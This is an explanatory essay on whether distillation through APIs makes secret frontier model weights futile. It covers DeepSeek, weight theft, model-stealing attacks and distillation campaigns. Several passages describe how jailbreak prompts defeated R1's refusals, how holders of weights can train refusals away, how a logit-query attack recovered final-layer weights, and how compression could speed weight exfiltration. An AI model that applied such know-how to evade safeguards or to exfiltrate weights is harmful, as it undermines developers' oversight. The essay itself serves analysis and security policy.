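# Does distillation make closing frontier model weights futile?

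## The January 2025 accusation and the argument against secret weights

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build them mostly sell access to the models and keep the weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities, so anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Customers of these closed models send prompts to the company's servers through an interface called an API and receive text back. Some other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

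The file containing a model's weights is worth guarding. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security think tank at Georgetown University, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that a thief who took it would have the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. She put the size of a leading model's file at probably several terabytes.

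Developers can get some of those abilities without the file through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about whether there is still any point in keeping weights secret if other developers distil a model without permission.

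### Two kinds of distillation

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. How much a student model can learn from a single answer depends on whether it receives all those probabilities or only the chosen tokens.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name while working on image and speech recognition at Google. Their student learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, because the wrong answers carry a lot of information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot. Numbers that small have little effect on training, so the three researchers flattened the distribution first. A network gives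 each option i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities q_i:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the "temperature" T above its usual value of 1 makes the probabilities more even. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained normally made 146 errors. A student network of the same size made 74 when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a large teacher network, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

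For a language model, this kind of distillation means minimising the following sum, where t runs over the positions in a text and v over the vocabulary:

−Σ_t Σ_v p_teacher(v | prompt, earlier tokens) · log p_student(v | prompt, earlier tokens)

API customers cannot do this, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the providers do not expose the information it needs. They can train on the text. If y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t, the student minimises

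−Σ_t log p_student(y_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

over all the answers collected. This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, except that the examples come from another model. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out an early form of it for machine translation: train a teacher, let it translate the training sentences, then train the student on the translations. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in that field, uses the terms soft distillation for matching probabilities and hard distillation for matching text.

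If the provider draws its answers at random from the teacher's own probabilities, the first and second sums have the same average over very many answers, so both train the student towards the same target. But the API customer sees only one draw per position, while the teacher's owner sees the whole distribution, so the customer needs more answers to compensate.

Public discussion uses the word "distillation" even more loosely. A Reuters report carried by The News in February 2026 described it as having an older model judge a newer model's answers, which is a real but different practice.

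### The accusation

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that began inside a hedge fund, released its model R1 in January 2025 and put the weights online. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before its final answer. DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*.

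The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models". OpenAI was more careful, saying on Wednesday that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". Its terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was also investigating. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024, and believed they might have links to DeepSeek.

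Nobody offered evidence that an outsider could check. Sacks gave no details, Microsoft declined to comment, and Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that OpenAI also declined to give details. So the public did not learn how much text had left through the API, who exactly had taken it, or whether any of it was used to train R1. Nolan pointed out that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it was. It was also unclear what DeepSeek could have copied, since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users. Nolan thought o1's visible answers might have been enough to help train a rival. Lambert recalls the accusation as a bolder one, that DeepSeek had used tricks to extract the hidden traces from the API.

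### DeepSeek's answer and OpenAI's memo

DeepSeek's fullest reply came with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the team first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This stage used no worked examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To begin training R1 itself, the team collected R1-Zero's solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and had another DeepSeek model tidy them.

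DeepSeek's team told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplementary material included in the revised preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add OpenAI text in the final phase of that training.

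DeepSeek also addressed the suspicion with an experiment, described in the supplement. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so the model could not have absorbed o1's reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This is decent evidence that a model can learn to reason this way without o1 as a teacher, but weaker evidence about what went into R1, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 had no OpenAI examples in it, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe did not need them. DeepSeek's denials, which concern reasoning examples and web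 pages, also do not cover the roughly 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning that R1 learned from, some of them reused from an earlier DeepSeek model's fine-tuning set.

OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the company said that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. Just Security quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and hid their access behind third-party routers. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that the memo described purchases through unauthorised resellers.

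This goes well beyond "reviewing indications" because OpenAI named a group of people and a method. It is still one company's account of a competitor, based on its own monitoring, and proof that DeepSeek's staff collected outputs would not show how much those outputs improved a model. In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated without qualification that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. Three US security agencies made a broader charge against DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The public evidence seems to best fit Toner's position that Chinese companies do distil American models, but that it is not clear how much this helps them.

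### The argument

The case against secret weights does not depend on what DeepSeek did. The charge about R1 could be false and the argument still sound, if somebody else could do what OpenAI described. Or the charge could be true and the argument fail, if the copied answers contributed little. It goes like this:

1. A company that sells a model has to release the model's outputs.
2. Those outputs are enough to train a close copy.
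3. The company cannot stop this copying at a cost it can bear.
4. So keeping the weights secret does not stop the model's abilities from spreading.

The first premise is almost self-evident, though companies do choose which outputs to release. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and told Nolan that it carefully decides which frontier capabilities to include in released models. A company could also stop selling API access and offer its best model only inside its own products. Lambert mentions this option but doubts that any leading laboratory will take it soon.

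The argument depends mostly on its second premise, in which the word "close" is vague. The best support available in early 2025 came from DeepSeek's own work. DeepSeek fine-tuned a mid-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. So distillation can beat a great deal of independent training. But R1 itself scored 79.8%, and DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its complete reasoning traces, which an outsider distilling o1 would not have had.

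People disagree about the third premise. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, held that a provider can stop distillation only by cutting off access. Lambert thinks that restricting it fully "seems almost impossible". Sacks said countermeasures would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". DeepSeek's remark about web pages is also relevant, because if a base model can pick up OpenAI's answers from the open web, some copying happens without an account that OpenAI could close. Nobody has said how much this copying helps.

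Even if all three premises are granted, two conclusions are possible. The strong one is that secrecy is futile because rivals gain about as much, about as soon, as if the company had published the weights, which requires a nearly equal copy to arrive quickly. The weaker conclusion is that secrecy protects only in part, because rivals get the model's abilities later, in a poorer form, or at some expense. This requires very little, and it fits OpenAI's conduct, since the company complains of leakage and keeps paying for defences.

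Few people have explicitly defended the strong version. The closest is probably a commenter in a 2026 online forum discussion of distillation, who had trouble seeing a practical or moral difference between selling tokens and selling weights, apart from a four-month lag. The commenter did not say where the four months came from, and a lag that long matters a good deal for some purposes. Two days before OpenAI's statement, Thompson complained that the leading laboratories were "effectively bearing the entire cost of training the leading edge" while everyone else was free-riding. He thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not distilled American models, but said that nobody knew for a fact that it had, and he did not conclude that closed weights were pointless. Lambert accepts something close to the third premise but doubts that distillation is crucial to what the Chinese laboratories can do.

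### What secrecy is for

Whether partial protection is worth having depends on what a developer wants from it. A developer might have at least four goals, and the argument applies more strongly to some than to others.

- Keeping a lead over rivals. Here the length of the lag decides nearly everything. Four months is a poor return if the aim is to stay ahead for good, and a valuable one if the leader needs only to reach some further stage first.
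- Earning back the cost of training. This is where Thompson's complaint bites. A copy does not have to equal the original to take its customers; it has to be good enough and cheaper. He thought the leading models likely to become commodities long before the data centres built to train them had paid off.
- Keeping safeguards attached to dangerous abilities. A company that runs the model itself can filter requests and ban users, while anyone holding the weights can train the refusals away, a risk that DeepSeek acknowledges for R1. A distilled copy may never have had the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the large developers' industry body, warns of copies that reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. For this aim the number of competent copiers matters less than whether one of them publishes the result.
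- Being able to withdraw a model. A company can switch off an API the day it discovers a serious flaw, and it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Students already trained on the model's answers would survive the shutdown. But the original would be gone from public use, and nobody could collect further answers from it.

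## What copied answers give and what stolen weights give

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gave an early and direct reply to this argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He wrote the essay in 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. His "security doomers" think that AI companies cannot keep the most capable state hackers out of their systems, or could do so only by slowing their own research too much. Brundage raises the distillation objection himself and answers that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, that some attackers will want the actual weights anyway, and that a company can guard a very large file that few people need to access.

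The claim about overstatement rests on one weak example. Brundage writes that even if R1 did draw on o1, it still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 was level with o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%) and well behind it on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). And since R1 may not have learned from o1 at all, the shortfall is little evidence of how much distillation can transfer.

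Brundage mostly asserts, rather than argues, that some attackers will still want the weights. He thinks there will "probably be some cases" and offers one tentative example, in which it matters a lot what the base model is. His better argument is that some weights will always be worth guarding, because they cost billions of dollars to produce or because their owner trained them on very sensitive data. A company is unlikely to sell public access to a model trained on such data, so a distiller would have no answers to copy.

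He makes the fullest case that companies can guard the weights file. The file runs to terabytes, the operator can limit how fast data leaves the building, and almost nobody, including the company's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights to use the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) made much the same case a year earlier, adding that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, calculated the effect of limiting access in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five employees, it would be about 90%.

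Brundage's argument about file size has held up less well. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold. After some retraining, it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test. They calculate that such compression could cut the time needed to smuggle out a model like GPT-4 from months to days. Their evidence that large models shrink even further is indirect, because they measured how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not how well the restored model works. File size alone probably protects less than Brundage assumed, so protection depends more on access limits and detection.

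### What a thief needs and gets

According to figures that RAND cites, stealing the weights saves a thief training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 or nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. To run the model, the thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture, which the weights file may reveal. DeepSeek's instructions for R1 describe running it on 16 GPUs, while the reinforcement learning alone took 512 of the same kind. Serving millions of customers would take far more than 16. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief could compete with the original owner on price.

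The thief can train away the refusals and, as Nevo points out, also escapes the owner's monitoring of the API. DeepSeek's safety tests show how much can depend on controls outside the weights. When its team attacked R1 with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, 85.9% of the model's answers were unsafe. DeepSeek's filtering system, which anyone running the weights can leave off, reduced that to 4.3%.

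A thief who steals a model's weights does not learn from them how to build the next model. Banerjee notes that weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer trained the model. They don't include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might extract some of these secrets by prompting it. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the other secrets too. Without them, a thief who wants to keep up has to break in again for each new generation or do the research.

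### What a distiller needs and gets

A distiller has to assemble more. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, lists access to the provider's API, a base model to serve as the student, and computing power for the fine-tuning. To this one can add a good set of prompts, since the student sees the teacher's behaviour only on the questions somebody thought to ask. The access costs money, or else false accounts and the risk of losing them. (Whether any of this counts as theft in law is a separate matter.)

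Much of a distilled model's ability comes from its base model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Qwen2, an Alibaba model from 2024, was trained on 7 trillion before any fine-tuning. To check their compression method, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a network with random weights on a billion tokens, and it did no better than guessing. So a distiller cannot make up for the lack of a capable base model with a modest number of copied answers, though capable open-weight models are now available for free.

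What the student learns also depends on whether the teacher's answers include the working. Jiang fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on a mathematics test when trained on worked solutions, but 31.4% when trained on final answers alone. Leaving out the working did not lower its coding score, presumably because a program already contains the steps that solve the problem. Both models were small and came from the same family, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier teacher.

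Security researchers distinguish between accurate and faithful copies of a model. An *accurate* copy performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, while a *faithful* copy gives nearly the same output for every input. Distillation aims for accuracy, whereas stolen weights are perfectly faithful, even on inputs that nobody has thought to test.

One attack falls between distillation and theft. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary API, with OpenAI's permission, to recover the final-layer weights of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to score each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than l, the scores can vary in only h independent directions. With enough queries, the researchers could work out h and then W, up to an ambiguity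 that no set of answers can resolve. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000.

Besides text, the attack needed two API features, one that showed users some token probabilities and one that let them push the model towards chosen tokens. The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that Google and OpenAI responded by limiting the use of both features together, which made the attack much more expensive. Anthropic had never offered the second feature and was not vulnerable. The post says the method probably could not extend to a whole model, because the steps between layers are not simple multiplications. An API can leak weights, but the known leak was small and providers could largely close it by changing the interface.

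### DeepSeek's students as a worked example

DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model provides the clearest public numbers on how much of a teacher model's ability a student acquires. DeepSeek trained several open-weight models besides the mid-sized Qwen one on the same 800,000 examples. In the table below, GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The table includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning, for comparison.

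| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
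| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 74.6% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of R1's size and keeps 91% of its AIME score and 87% of its GPQA score. The GPQA figure slightly overstates the student's ability because guessing among the four options earns 25%. Counting only points above that, the student keeps about 80% of R1's score. The smallest student keeps 36% of R1's AIME score and, above guessing, only about 19% of its GPQA score. It comes much closer to R1 on MATH-500, which is easier, so a claim that a copy is "90% as good" means little without the name of the test.

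The smallest student also beats GPT-4o comfortably on both mathematics tests but does much worse on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It learned a good deal of R1's skill at contest mathematics without gaining a large model's breadth. The Llama student, though more than twice the size of the best Qwen student, does slightly worse on AIME and better on GPQA, which again suggests that the choice of base model matters.

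These results don't show the most a rival could achieve. A company trying to match the frontier would use a much larger student than these and follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left out but says "could substantially boost model performance". But these students had the complete reasoning traces, which a closed model's customers may not get. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several times over, but also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

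### Models that nobody outside can query

A distiller cannot start until the developer lets it query the model. Suppose a developer finishes a model at the start of January and uses it internally until releasing it at the start of April. A distiller who needs four months to collect answers and train on them would have its copy at the start of August. A thief who stole the weights as soon as the model was finished would have it seven months earlier.

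If the developer holds a model back for h months and copying takes c months, the distiller is h + c months behind, here 3 + 4 = 7. The thief is behind only by the time the theft takes, which is zero in the example but could be weeks or months if the developer throttles outgoing data well. Measuring from the release date gives a lag of only four months because it leaves out the three months before release. Better distillation can shorten c but not h, so even an instant copy would come three months late. If the developer finishes a new model every six months, by August it already has the successor to the model that the distiller has just matched.

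The developer chooses h, and Epoch AI observes that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. If a model never goes on sale, the distiller waits forever. The possibility that models will be withheld is a much better reason to expect theft than the one Brundage gives. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is well worth stealing if it speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical case, a company's internal model makes its research five times faster, and a country that steals the model gets the same boost. He is less sure that theft would be worthwhile otherwise, since the company would tighten its security afterwards and the thief might get only one chance. He adds that stolen frontier weights are not worth much on the market if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

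### What open release would add

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival can use the model without distilling it and, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes, can customise it beyond what the developer intended. The futility argument overlooks these advantages when it treats selling answers as nearly equivalent to publishing the weights. The rival could still use distillation to move the model's abilities into a smaller model or one of its own design, and having the weights would make this easier.

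A rival with the weights gets the teacher's full token probabilities and complete reasoning traces, which API customers usually lack. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that people who wanted to distil reasoning turned more often to open models once closed APIs stopped returning the traces. The token probabilities are easiest to use when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't.

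The probabilities also allow a method called on-policy distillation. A student that trains only on the teacher's text never sees its own mistakes. When it later writes for itself and makes a slip, it is in a situation that no training example covered, so it is more likely to slip again. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token a_t by

log p_teacher(a_t | prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_student(a_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

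Training then makes tokens with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Lambert borrows an analysis from research on imitation learning to explain why this could matter. If the student errs at a rate ε per step over an answer of L steps, its accumulated error can grow as fast as εL² when it copies finished examples, but only as fast as εL when the teacher corrects its own attempts. Doubling the answer's length would quadruple the bound on the error for copying but only double it for correction. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models, where a step is not simply right or wrong. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, and an API that returns only finished answers does not supply them.

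The developer could not slow any of this by closing an account, raising the price or hiding the reasoning, because the copying would happen on other people's computers.

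## How much copying helped and how far the copies trail

When OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025, it did not say how much text had left through its API. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did publish numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services, which resell access and hide who the customer is. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

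Anthropic later attributed a bigger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, the operators used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
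|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot in September 2026.

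All the counts in the table come from Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. SCSP calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified. DeepSeek's denials about R1 came before these figures and don't address them. The Chinese government has defended distillation in general. When US Commerce Department officials complained at meetings in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete. That account comes from a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

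Reuters also found evidence that does not depend on the American companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and some of the researchers openly describe what they did. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. These projects show that the practice is ordinary, but they are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes.

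An exchange can be one line long or run to many pages, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much was copied. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. That is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek, the company that started the argument, had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's count, at 150,000. At the same length, those would come to a little over one billion tokens.

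### What the copied answers contributed

The strongest official claim is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. The scale shows how badly the companies wanted the data, but the data could have improved their models only modestly. The agencies add that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

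A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how far distillation could make up for a smaller computing budget. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the resulting models matched others that had needed more initial training. On GPQA, those others had needed several times more, and on MATH, orders of magnitude more. The difference between those two results is a reason for caution. Across a broader set of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat rivals of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one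 part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet come fairly close to them. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that copying reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could work as though it had four-tenths, which is a lot of help but still leaves it with a large handicap. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which would be odd if they were mainly copying.

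Nathan Lambert puts the contribution lower and thinks it is falling. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he replies to Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert says the strongest models cost too much to use this way, and that having one model grade another's attempts is messy and would not improve performance much. Anthropic did catch DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks DeepSeek did too little of this to have much effect.

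Lambert thinks copied answers matter mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer might use about a million prompts to get a model started on a kind of reasoning. They help most when the model enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. After that, the developer has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. As developers expand that later work, the head start accounts for less of the final result. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, which publish their training data, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models.

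Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' answers, goes further, arguing in a June 2026 blog post that losing access to American models would not slow the Chinese laboratories much. He says the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, where the model learns from its own attempts. The model must get some problems right before it can improve this way. Copied examples get it to that point cheaply, but a developer can instead sample many attempts from the model, keep the correct ones, train on them and repeat. American companies buy their starting examples from human experts, and Millidge sees no reason Chinese companies could not hire Chinese experts.

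R1-Zero, which learned without any worked examples, supports Millidge's view that a company can manage without copying, but it doesn't show that the head start from copying is worth little. DeepSeek's mid-sized student did far better by distillation than a model of the same size did by reinforcement learning alone, and both of Millidge's substitutes require computing power or money. His view is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's, since copying could save a company several-fold even if it could manage more slowly without it. The "critical core" claim is harder to defend on the public evidence.

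### Checking the agencies' list

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve were released, according to dates collected by Epoch AI. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, after the period the agencies give. These models could have helped only with later versions, such as the R1 update of May 2025 or V3.2 that December.

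That leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. None of these writes long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, the model at the centre of the original accusation, is not on the list, so the advisory adds almost nothing to the case that DeepSeek built the first R1 by copying o1. The agencies' list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

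They claim that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3. Lambert thinks that, on this timeline, training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no impact on K3, though it could help future models.

Moonshot could have started collecting data on the first day, as MiniMax did with a new Claude model, and five weeks may be enough to add some examples late in training. But K3's scores do not suggest that it gained much from Fable 5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, SCSP puts K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out about twelve weeks before K3, also scored 158. Both sides may be partly right, since Moonshot could have taken the data and gained little from it.

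### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the lag using open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had replaced it.

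The choice of index matters even more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that when Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a forum thread from November, pointed out that it scored only 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had passed on 23 April. By that measure, K3.1 Pro was six months behind at launch.

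The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in two ways for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it attempted a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. Epoch AI's Barry made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3 in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

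| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general benchmarks | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
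| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6–7 months |

The lag shrank a great deal before 2025. Using Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 when R1 came out. By November 2025 it had grown back to about 9. Epoch AI used to put the average lag of open models at three months, and now says four. Raschka's figures, measured when each model's weights were released, show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

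In hacking, AISI did find that the lag, which was 6–10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. Barry's later figure is no shorter, though it comes from a different test. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed at several months since early 2025, without steadily closing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a nine-month lag as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold.

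### Why the lag does not settle the argument

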